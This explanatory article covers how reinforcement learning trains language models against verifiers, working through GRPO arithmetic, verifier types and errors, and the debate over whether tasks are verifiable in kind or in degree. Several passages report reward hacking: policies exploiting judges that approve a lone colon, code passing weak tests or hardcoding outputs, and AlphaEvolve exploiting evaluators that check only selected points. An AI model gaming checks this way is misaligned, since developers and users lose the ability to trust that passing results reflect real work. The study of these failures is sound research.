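# Verifiable and unverifiable tasks in reinforcement learning: two kinds of task, or degrees of verification cost?

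## How reinforcement learning uses a verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A language model tries answers, such as answers to a mathematics problem, a request for a computer program, or a request for advice. Developers usually apply the method after the model has learned to write fluently from large quantities of text. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress in models' ability to reason.

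Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell good answers from bad. A computer can check an arithmetic answer against the known result in a fraction of a second, but it has no equivalent result to check an essay against. People therefore often divide tasks into "verifiable" ones, such as mathematics and code, and "unverifiable" ones, such as writing, advice and research judgement, and many expect fast progress only on the verifiable ones. Others dispute this division, and the disagreement is about what happens during training.

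The *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy at one task. Each rollout receives a number called the *reward*, which training is designed to increase. The *verifier* is the program, person or other model that assigns the reward.

### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each beginning with 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic. The policy wrote 16 rollouts for each question, or 512 per step. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the 16 attempts at a question differ, and often some reach the right answer while others miss it. A program then scored every rollout on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning stood between the prescribed tags. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions and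 set no conditions on how the model should reason. The training software then compared each rollout's reward with the average for its question, and adjusted the policy's parameters to make rollouts above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

The rule for that comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For rollout *i* with reward *r_i*, it computes an *advantage*:

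A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the rewards in the group of rollouts for that question. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how well the policy is likely to do, and compares rollouts with that estimate. GRPO compares them with the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that second model.

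Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight numbers sum to zero, since two strong pushes upward balance six weaker ones downward. Other splits give other sizes of push:

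| Right rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

Every token in a rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets the same advantage, so if a rollout reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel, training reinforces the mistakes along with everything else. Two restraints keep the policy from changing too abruptly. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of an output, and the other is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from an earlier copy of itself.

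A question contributes nothing to the update when all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, as in the first and last rows of the table, because every reward equals the mean and every difference is zero. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one question is exactly the contrast between its right and wrong rollouts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. For eight rollouts, that multiplier is 0.5 when they split evenly, 0.43 when two are right, and 0 when they all agree.

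Such silent groups are common. If the policy solves a question with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, this probability is less than 1% for a question the policy solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model, solved each in 64 attempts. At eight rollouts per problem, 44% of the groups would give no signal. At 64 rollouts the figure is still 17%, and 11.2% of the problems would give no signal at any group size in this calculation, because the model had solved them either every time or never.

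So a faultless verifier does not guarantee that a policy can learn a task. If a problem is so hard that every rollout fails, training has no signal to learn from, however clear the criterion of success. Developers can at least avoid wasting updates on such problems. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, proposes drawing more questions than a batch needs and filtering out those on which the rollouts all pass or all fail.

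Some developers also drop the division by the standard deviation. The division magnifies the advantages in groups where nearly all the rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. If one rollout in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 with the division and +0.88 without it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves the division out because dividing gives extra weight to questions that are too hard or too easy for the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, without the division, a rare success on a hard question counts for less, even though it may be exactly what the policy should learn from.

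### What can serve as a verifier

The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used rewards from a trained model, even though its questions were mathematics problems with known answers. Quite different things can serve as the verifier, and they differ in what someone has to prepare.

*Answer matching* compares an attempt with a reference answer, meaning a known good answer. A program extracts the final answer from the rollout, tidies the notation and checks whether it matches the reference. Some checks are stricter than others. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) requires an identical string for one set of factual questions, but for mathematics it uses a program that recognises equivalent expressions. A similar method works without a reference answer when the prompt sets explicit constraints, such as a word limit, because a short function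 can check whether the response meets them.

For code, the verifier can use *unit tests*, running the policy's program on prepared inputs and checking the outputs. The Olmo 3 team tried two rewards, one equal to the fraction of tests passed and the other equal to 1 only if the program passed every test. For part of their data, they had a language model write a solution and a set of tests for each problem. They kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. So although running a test is mechanical, the test itself can depend on a model's guess about what the program should do.

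A *proof checker* confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows from the ones before. It does not need a reference proof. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

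A *reward model* is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, so it can score essays as well as arithmetic. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from another of its models. That model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The technique also applies to tasks that people think of as mechanical. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) trains a similar model to predict whether a program would pass its tests, so that the tests don't have to be run.

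An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer. If it is given a reference answer, it mostly has to compare the two. In *Selective Prediction*, the judge receives the question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and outputs yes or no. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its own assessment of quality. Olmo 3's training uses a judge both with and without references for general conversation, and the judge outputs a score between 0 and 1. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a judge's verdicts improve substantially when it compares several responses side by side, particularly on tasks without a checkable answer. Some developers also give the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria to grade one by one.

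*Human experts* can grade almost anything they understand, but not at the volume a training run requires. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Grading them at one minute each would take a person about 89,000 hours, and a long proof or a legal memo takes much longer than a minute. Grading individual steps of reasoning takes even more work than grading final answers, and *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* gives the expense of such labels as one reason for avoiding them. In practice, people mostly contribute their judgement beforehand, by writing the answer key, tests or preference data that a cheaper verifier then uses.

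### When the verifier is wrong

Any of these verifiers can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad answer that earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests meant to show whether a repair works. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker allowed repeated tries found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A *false negative* is a good answer that the verifier rejects. For example, a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". Better checkers also make this error. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference.

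In GRPO, these mistakes directly affect how the policy is trained. Suppose the verifier also passes one of the wrong answers in the group of eight with two right answers. All three passed answers then have an advantage of +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two right answers, that answer's advantage is −0.38 and training makes it less likely. The distortion is largest when all eight answers are wrong and the verifier passes one. Every advantage should have been zero, but the passed answer gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

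A policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors if they follow a pattern, but not if they are random. When a verifier wrongly accepts answers that have a particular feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature, and the false positive becomes an *exploitable error*. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe LLM judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A policy that produces this response by chance is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to produce it again. The evidence they gathered suggests that the damage to training depends more on whether an error is exploitable than on how often it occurs.

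*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better. In one DeepSeek training run that used its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, got worse. According to DeepSeek, a reward model with systematic biases leads the policy to write answers that score well but that people would not prefer. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the policy having any notion of cheating, because training reinforces whatever the verifier rewards.

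### Where the word "verifiable" came from

Reward models were widely used before anyone spoke of verifiable rewards. They are part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which developers use mainly to make models better at open-ended conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that responses in such conversation have no reference answer, that their quality depends on human preference, and that preferences are costly to collect at scale. So developers collect a large set of preferences once, train a reward model on them, and use it to score every later rollout. Training maximises the reward model's score minus the penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy.

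The phrase *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, dates from November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI published *Tulu 3* (2024), its recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The method kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a "verification function", which gave 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The optimiser was PPO, so the definition of RLVR doesn't require GRPO or any other particular algorithm. Training used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with answer keys and half instructions with checkable constraints. *Tulu 3* presents the method as a simpler form of existing approaches, including training on feedback from running code. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smaller of two models rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the larger stayed at 93.5%.

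DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous two months later. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with simple rules as the only source of reward. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in long runs. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, however, it combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for general requests. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since more steps risked reward hacking.

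In this early usage, "verifiable" described both a kind of verifier, a fixed program with no learned judgement, and the tasks for which such a program was available. The term has since also been applied to training without such a program. Olmo 3, from the institute that coined the term, has a training stage called RLVR with roughly 100,000 prompts, about a fifth of which are general chat. An LLM judge scores the chat responses, in some cases with no reference answer, and the report describes a "non-verifiable reward signal" within the stage. Tasks that have such a program can also be trained without it. Yin and colleagues trained one policy on competition mathematics with an answer checker, and another on the same problems with a reward model that had no access to the answers.

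An answer key can be wrong, and a test suite can cover too few cases. A judge with a good reference answer may be more reliable than either, which raises the question of whether "verifiable" is a yes-or-no property of a task.

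## The case for two kinds of task

People who hold the *two-camp view* think reinforcement learning works well only on tasks that have an exact check, meaning a fixed procedure that gives the right verdict on any answer. They think a task either has such a check or doesn't. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, expressed something close to this view in a November 2025 blog post. He wrote that ordinary software easily automates what people can specify, while trained neural networks easily automate what people can verify. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the post's list of what a model needs to "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start, efficient, so that many attempts are possible, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

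Karpathy expects AI to progress rapidly on verifiable tasks, possibly past the ability of top experts, while creative and strategic work lags. For tasks that can't be verified, developers have to hope that skill carries over from the tasks they can train on, or rely on imitating human examples, which he considers weaker. He treats verifiability as partly a matter of degree, since he says that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to automate. Few people hold the two-camp view without a similar qualification, but there are still serious, independent arguments for a sharp line.

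### Exact checks hold up under training

The best-known argument comes from experience with long training runs. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek said it scored answers with rules wherever it could because rules are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* gave fuller reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether to grade final answers or individual steps. DeepSeek had already seen reward hacking, and it said that retraining the reward model to counter this takes substantial computing power and complicates the training process.

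A reward model can get worse during training even if its parameters stay fixed, as a program's code does, because the answers it has to grade change. It learns from a sample of answers and is most reliable on answers like those. As training changes the policy, the policy's answers move away from that sample and tend to move towards whatever the reward model overrates. A perfect checker never overrates an answer, so the policy can earn the reward only by being correct, however much training changes it.

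The difference matters more because training runs are so large. If a judge wrongly passed one rollout in a thousand, it would reward about 5,300 mistakes over the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, even if the rate never rose. The rate will rise if the mistakes are exploitable. So a judge that is good enough to compare two finished models on a few hundred questions may be far from good enough to train one.

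DeepSeek concluded that a reward assigned by a model becomes "more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses", and gave writing as an example of a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward. For such tasks, it relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short. But DeepSeek expects machines to surpass people at tasks that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex those tasks are for humans.

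This is good evidence that developers could not safely run long training against the reward models they had at the time, but weaker evidence about learned judges in general. DeepSeek was reporting on its own runs, and the hacking it documented involved the reward model for helpfulness, not one trained to grade mathematics. A better judge might remain reliable through longer training.

### Some tasks have no agreed answer

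A better judge would not help, though, if there is no correct verdict. Two experienced readers can disagree about which of two poems is better without either being mistaken. A developer could pay a hundred more readers and learn which poem most of them prefer, but that would be a fact about the readers. Spending more on checking makes the verdict on a mathematics problem more likely to be correct, but on this argument it cannot do the same for a verdict on the poems.

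DeepSeek's training of V3 reflects the distinction. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, when a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model checked whether the policy's response matched it. For creative writing, which has no definitive right answer, the reward model received only the question and the response, so the standard for judging the response had to come from the reward model itself.

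This argument is easy to stretch too far. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, points out that "easy to verify" does not mean "has a definite answer". Whether a reaction pathway will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy specific constraints has no single correct version, yet checking the constraints is fairly easy. Toner thinks writing the poem would suit reinforcement learning much better than predicting the reaction.

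A defender of the view that there are two kinds of task can reply that checking whether a poem meets its constraints doesn't show whether it is good. That seems right, but the argument doesn't cover every task usually called unverifiable. Legal and medical advice, for example, contains many claims that are true or false, even if checking them requires an expert. The argument applies best to matters of taste and to questions on which people want different things.

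### Some results take years

Other tasks have a right answer, but we learn it too late to train on it. A scientist with good research taste picks problems that turn out to be worth working on, and it can take a decade to find out whether the choice was good. Business and political strategy have the same problem.

Long-term tasks, such as running a laboratory for five years, fail two of Karpathy's conditions. GRPO requires several attempts at the same question, but nobody can reset the laboratory after five years to try other strategies. A single outcome is also weak evidence of the quality of a decision, since a poor strategy can succeed by luck.

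Much shorter delays already cause trouble. DeepSeek made only limited use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports no large improvement over the company's previous model on those tasks. But this example also shows a weakness in the argument. Tests can check software, so the obstacle was waiting time, which DeepSeek proposed to reduce by running evaluations in the background while training continued. A sharp line between the two kinds of task requires some point at which waiting becomes hopeless and nothing faster can replace the real result.

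The obvious replacement is a judge that reads a research plan and predicts how it will turn out. Toner sees the appeal, since a language model can evaluate almost anything, but its evaluation may not match what the developer cares about. She is also optimistic because people can often judge work that they couldn't do themselves. She calls herself a terrible designer, for example, but she can tell a high-quality logo from an amateur one. The *generation-verification gap* is researchers' term for the difference between how hard something is to make and how hard it is to assess.

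The disagreement is about whether research plans can be judged the way logos can. A judge can see everything that makes a logo good, but the facts that will decide whether a research plan was good may not be known to anyone yet. A judge could learn from past cases, but there are few long research programmes, and their records mostly cover the path someone took, not the alternatives. A commenter on Toner's essay makes the related point that mastering research taste at the frontier takes experience in the particular field. However, many long projects contain parts that someone can check sooner. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the class of verifiable tasks is larger than it looks once it includes the necessary components of larger tasks.

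### Toner's two questions

The arguments so far are about which tasks developers can train on directly. According to Toner, how much that matters for AI progress depends on where, beyond mathematics and coding, a computer can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how much improvement on automatically graded tasks will carry over to other work.

She puts grading at the centre because it affects how far training can scale. Human graders limit how many attempts a policy gets, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. AI companies have plenty of money, but spending more can't easily make up for the time human grading takes. Once grading is automatic, computing power becomes the main limit on how long training can run. The automatic check is also useful after training, because the model can attempt a problem many times and submit the answer that passes.

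The two-camp view is pessimistic on both questions. It holds that few other areas can be graded automatically and that training in the graded areas does not spill over much to the rest. Toner thinks at least one of the answers has to be favourable for AI to keep advancing rapidly. She guesses that developers will find automatic grading for some further areas, but only for a small proportion of what people want AI to do. She also expects enough spillover that small, hand-picked training sets, of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per area, will produce excellent performance across a much wider range.

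Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also separates the two kinds of task. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Some of his remaining doubt was about events such as an invasion of Taiwan. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR (a gene-editing technique) or writing a novel. He was almost certain there was a reliable path to those as well.

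Patel objected that emphasising verification suggested doubt that the models generalise, since people become good at things whether or not anyone can verify the results. Amodei answered that he already saw many skills carrying over, which was why he was almost sure. In the scenario that worries him, models master all the verifiable tasks and many of the skills carry over, but not all of them. "It's not a binary thing," he said. His remark therefore supports the claim that the uncertainty is about unverifiable tasks, but not the stronger claim that models will make no progress on them.

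### Where researchers draw the line

Technical papers often state the division more firmly than Toner or Amodei do. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, study how a trained model can pick out its own best answers when no verifier is available. They set out the contrast in a table, which in shortened form runs:

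| | Verifiable domains | Hard-to-verify domains |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Engineering, mathematics, reasoning, code | Healthcare, enterprise |
| How to check | Solvers, symbolic comparison, running tests | LLM judges, human evaluation |
| Form of the answer | A standard form and a reference solution | Open-ended, with rubrics in place of references |
| Cost of checking | Low enough for large-scale training | High enough to limit scale severely |
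| Ranking of answers | Absolute, by correctness | Relative preferences only |
| Reward in training | Exact, 0 or 1 | A proxy for quality |

They write that grading an answer to a verifiable task takes milliseconds and costs a fraction of a cent, so researchers can run millions of rollouts. They also warn that reward models in unverifiable domains generalise poorly and are prone to over-optimisation, the same problem DeepSeek described.

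The table combines differences in kind, such as whether an answer has a standard form, with differences in how much work verification takes, and the two can classify the same task differently. Engineering is in the verifiable column because a simulator can test a design. But Giannone and colleagues elsewhere count large-scale engineering as hard to verify, because a detailed simulation of airflow takes hours and a developer may need to test thousands of designs. They concede that almost nothing is strictly unverifiable given enough time, expertise and computing power, and they describe verification as a spectrum. Their two columns are best read as a summary of what is practical to verify at scale.

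Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two kinds of task by the type of verifier. Roitman lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games with a winner as domains suited to RLVR. He says its key advantage over RLHF is the "absence of reward model error". A method without a reward model can't suffer from that model's errors, but its reward can still be wrong. Roitman himself warns that a policy can pass weak tests or write the expected outputs directly into its program. He says RLVR can fail only when a wrong answer passes, but a checker can also reject correct answers.

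### What the two-camp view predicts

Suppose a developer ranked tasks by the cost of a trustworthy check and trained on each with the same amount of computing power. If only cost mattered, the gains should shrink gradually as the cost rose. The view that there are two kinds of task predicts large gains up to the last task with an exact check, then a sharp drop. It also predicts that longer training with an exact check should keep helping for as long as the policy has something to learn, while with a learned judge, answer quality should peak and then fall even as the reward keeps rising.

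The highest level that models can reach should also differ between the two kinds of task. Toner observes that automatically graded domains are often the ones where AI can most feasibly go far beyond people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned Go by playing against itself, so human skill did not limit how well it could play. By contrast, a model that learns by imitating human text tends towards human performance.

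The drop is hard to test for because it requires measuring quality on tasks that lack an exact check. The final stage of *DeepSeek-R1*'s training, which ended with preference rewards, raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 62.1% to 87.6%, and on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 75.6% to 92.3%. The score on the AIME mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. These results look like the opposite of what the two-camp view predicts, but the model had already had a long stage of training on mathematics, and language models grade both general tests. DeepSeek had also used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect preferences for its reward model, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that such graders score highly. A cleaner experiment would train with a learned judge on problems with an exact check, and use that check only to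 measure the result.

The simplest objection to dividing tasks into two kinds is that exact checks make mistakes too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes reward hacking even when the verifier is an answer key or a set of tests. A defender of the division can reply that these mistakes are bugs that a programmer can find and fix, whereas a learned judge will always have some exploitable weakness. This defence works only if the bugs are rare or harmless enough in practice. If they aren't, the important difference is between verifiers that a policy can exploit and verifiers that it can't, and some programs will be exploitable.

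## The case for a gradient of verification cost

People who hold the *gradient view* think tasks differ in *verification cost*, meaning whatever it takes to judge an answer reliably. They agree that a sum is easier to check than an essay, but they see no line dividing checkable tasks from uncheckable ones. Reinforcement learning works best where verification cost is low, and it spreads to more tasks as that cost falls.

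Karpathy came close to this position in an April 2026 talk. When an interviewer asked what still felt automatable only from a distance, he answered that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", according to the transcript in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026). He could imagine a council of LLM judges giving something reasonable even for writing. This was a guess, and he didn't discuss how well such a council would work over a long training run.

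### Wei's verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher who had worked at Google and OpenAI, set out the view more fully in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He begins by comparing how hard a task is with how hard its answers are to check. Solving a sudoku takes many trials, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

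This comparison is a ratio, but training depends more on the absolute effort of checking. A computer can check a 900-digit sum only by redoing it, but that takes far less than a second, so the sum is easy to train on. Wei also cites Instagram, which engineers took years to build but a layperson can quickly see is working. But having a person spend even a few minutes on each of several million rollouts would take too long, and a layperson would miss a security flaw.

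The *verifier's law* is about how verifiable a task is, regardless of how much effort it takes to solve. Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties, and a task can have more or less of each.

One is objective truth, by which he means that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Agreement can be partial, and preparation can increase it. *CAPE* (2025), a proposal for training models against written specifications, cites an experiment by Su and colleagues covering medicine, chemistry, economics and education. Different language models largely agreed on whether answers were right when they had an expert-written reference answer. Models can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement is only indirect evidence that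 the verdicts were correct.

A task should also be fast to verify, ideally within a few seconds, and scalable, so that many solutions can be checked at once. Speeds vary widely. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, contrast a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which takes years to succeed or fail. Scalability varies too, since a developer can rent a thousand more computers to check solutions much more easily than it can hire a thousand more doctors.

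Low noise means that the verdict closely follows the solution's real quality, which it can do to any degree. The last property, continuous reward, means that it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring the distances between cylinders, rather than counting the ones that touched, made the search faster and more successful because it rewards arrangements that are nearly right. Similarly, GRPO gets no signal from eight rollouts that all fail a pass-or-fail check, but it could use a score that ranked the failures.

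Wei notes that most benchmarks lack this property, because each answer is either right or wrong, and suggests averaging over many questions to get a continuous score. The average is useful for comparing two models, but it can't show which of eight failed attempts at one question came closest to being right.

Karpathy's three conditions for practising a task overlap with Wei's list. "Efficient" covers speed and scale, and "rewardable" covers much of the rest, but "resettable" has no counterpart. Resettability also comes in degrees. A program can restore a chess position instantly and a software project in seconds, and a chemist can repeat an experiment with fresh materials, but nobody can repeat a negotiation with the same customer as though the last one hadn't happened. *The verifiability gradient*, zby's personal note on building software with language models, gives an example of a partly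 rewardable task. When a model has to return data in a fixed format, a program can check the format but not whether the content is right.

### What a trustworthy check costs

Verification cost has four parts: the preparation before any answer arrives, the resources used to check each answer, the delay before the verdict, and the error that remains afterward.

Wei considers preparation one of the most important ideas in his post, because work done in advance makes every later check easier. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests can check it quickly. Preparation helps less when the task is to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous ones will settle many answers, but a checker still has to look up any player who isn't on it.

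If preparation costs *F* and serves *N* attempts, and checking each attempt costs *c*, the average cost per verdict is F/N + c. Suppose a specialist who charges $160 an hour takes an hour to write a reference answer, and comparing an attempt with it costs one cent. If the policy makes 16 attempts at the question, each verdict costs $10.01. If the question is used ten times in training, with 16 attempts each time, each verdict costs $1.01. Paying the specialist to spend 15 minutes grading each attempt would cost $40 per verdict, regardless of the number of attempts.

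An answer key still needs a new entry for every question. *CAPE* proposes reducing this work with reusable rules. Instead of commissioning 10,000 reference answers, a developer could write one rule listing the drugs a hospital approves and apply it to every answer that recommends a drug. But the rule can't determine whether an approved drug is the right one for the patient.

Slow checks can make training impractical even when they are free. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait an hour for its rewards, the waiting alone would take more than 14 months. With a wait of a day per step, it would take more than 28 years. Developers can continue training during some of this waiting, but then the policy trains on rewards for answers that an older version of it produced.

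Catalini and colleagues combine price and delay in a formula for human checking, in which the cost of verifying a task is

c = w × t / S

where *t* is the time until the truth comes out, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is the checker's wage, which rises with experience. An experienced checker can often anticipate the outcome without waiting for it, but also charges more. If twice the experience triples the wage, the check becomes 50% more expensive. The formula is part of a theoretical model of firms that supervise AI workers, and it has no term for preparation or for mistakes, but like Wei's law it places tasks on a continuum.

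The table puts eight tasks in rough order of verification cost. The order is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Task | Preparation | Price per answer | Delay | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two long numbers | A short program | Almost nothing | Far under a second | Almost none |
| Competition mathematics | An answer key | Almost nothing | About a second | Unfamiliar notation, lucky guesses |
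| Programming exercise | Tests with good coverage | A little computing | Seconds | Faults the tests miss |
| Scheduling jobs in a data centre | A simulator | More computing | Minutes or more | Differences between simulator and reality |
| Medical question | An expert's reference answer | One call to an LLM judge | Seconds | The judge's mistakes, good answers unlike the reference |
| Facts in a long essay | Access to sources | Many searches or hours of work | Minutes to hours | Missed or disputed claims |
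| Better catalyst for a reaction | A laboratory procedure | Materials and staff | Days | Measurement noise |
| Healthier diet | A trial with volunteers | Very high | Years | Chance, volunteers who break the diet |

The tasks at the two ends of the table are easy to order, but the order of those in the middle is debatable. An LLM judge can grade a medical answer faster than a simulator can test a scheduling rule, so the medical question belongs lower in the table only if the judge's mistakes are given a lot of weight. To add up the four parts, a developer has to decide how much money or time it would spend to avoid an error, and developers with different purposes will decide differently.

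Parts of a single piece of work can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Karpathy complained in his talk that models write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He suspected that training included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and thought nothing fundamental prevented developers from adding one. Developers can easily test whether a program runs correctly, but the tests don't show how hard it would be for another programmer to maintain.

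### What AlphaEvolve shows about cheap checks

Wei's main example of what easy verification makes possible is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, a function that scores any candidate. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the system includes some of the better programs in later prompts. Wei calls this a clever form of guess-and-check. The models' parameters don't change, so AlphaEvolve is search, not reinforcement learning. Its results show how far a system can get with a good evaluator, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model would learn from the same scores.

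Wei illustrates the ideal problem with a puzzle: find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Everyone agrees on what "smallest" means, and a program can measure thousands of packings quickly, accurately and on a continuous scale. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. For an unsolved problem like this, he adds, the method doesn't have to work on anything else, because the solution is valuable in itself. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

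AlphaEvolve also shows that the boundary between verifiable and unverifiable tasks can move. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed evaluators that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, because it worked through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models and needs only thousands, so it can spend around 100 compute-hours on each. A million checks at FunSearch's limit would take about 330,000 processor-hours, and 3,000 checks at 100 hours each would take 300,000. The machines differ, and these are not the totals that either system used, but the comparison shows how a better model can make tasks with long checks practical by needing fewer checks, even if each check takes as much compute as before.

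AlphaEvolve can also reduce the average price of evaluation by running a quick test first and saving the full evaluation for candidates that pass. If the quick test costs one cent, the full evaluation costs $10 and 5% of candidates pass, the average is 51 cents per candidate. However, the quick test might reject a good candidate.

Google's use of AlphaEvolve in its own data centres shows how preparation can make a task easier to check. The task was to assign computing jobs to machines so that less capacity went to waste. Google could not rerun the same day in a real data centre with thousands of different rules, so the developers tested AlphaEvolve's rules in a simulator with records of past workloads. They tested the best rule on more recent workloads and then introduced it across the company. Measurements afterwards confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovered an average of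 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

Reports differ on how long it takes to prepare a problem for such a system. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and needed at most a few hours, on average, to set each one up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Those months may have covered many experiments, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that writing an evaluator takes longer when people are still working out what they want than when a problem already has a precise score.

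An evaluator can give a precise score and still miss errors. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that tested a condition only at selected points when it was supposed to hold everywhere.

In 2025, verification cost also rose steeply within one of their problems in pure mathematics as the number of dimensions increased. A *Kakeya set* contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians look for the smallest ones. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found new constructions and another Google system, Deep Think, derived formulas for their size. The researchers could compare the formulas with computed values, and they used a third system, AlphaProof, to produce a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so they checked the proof by hand. They also checked the five-dimensional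 proof by hand.

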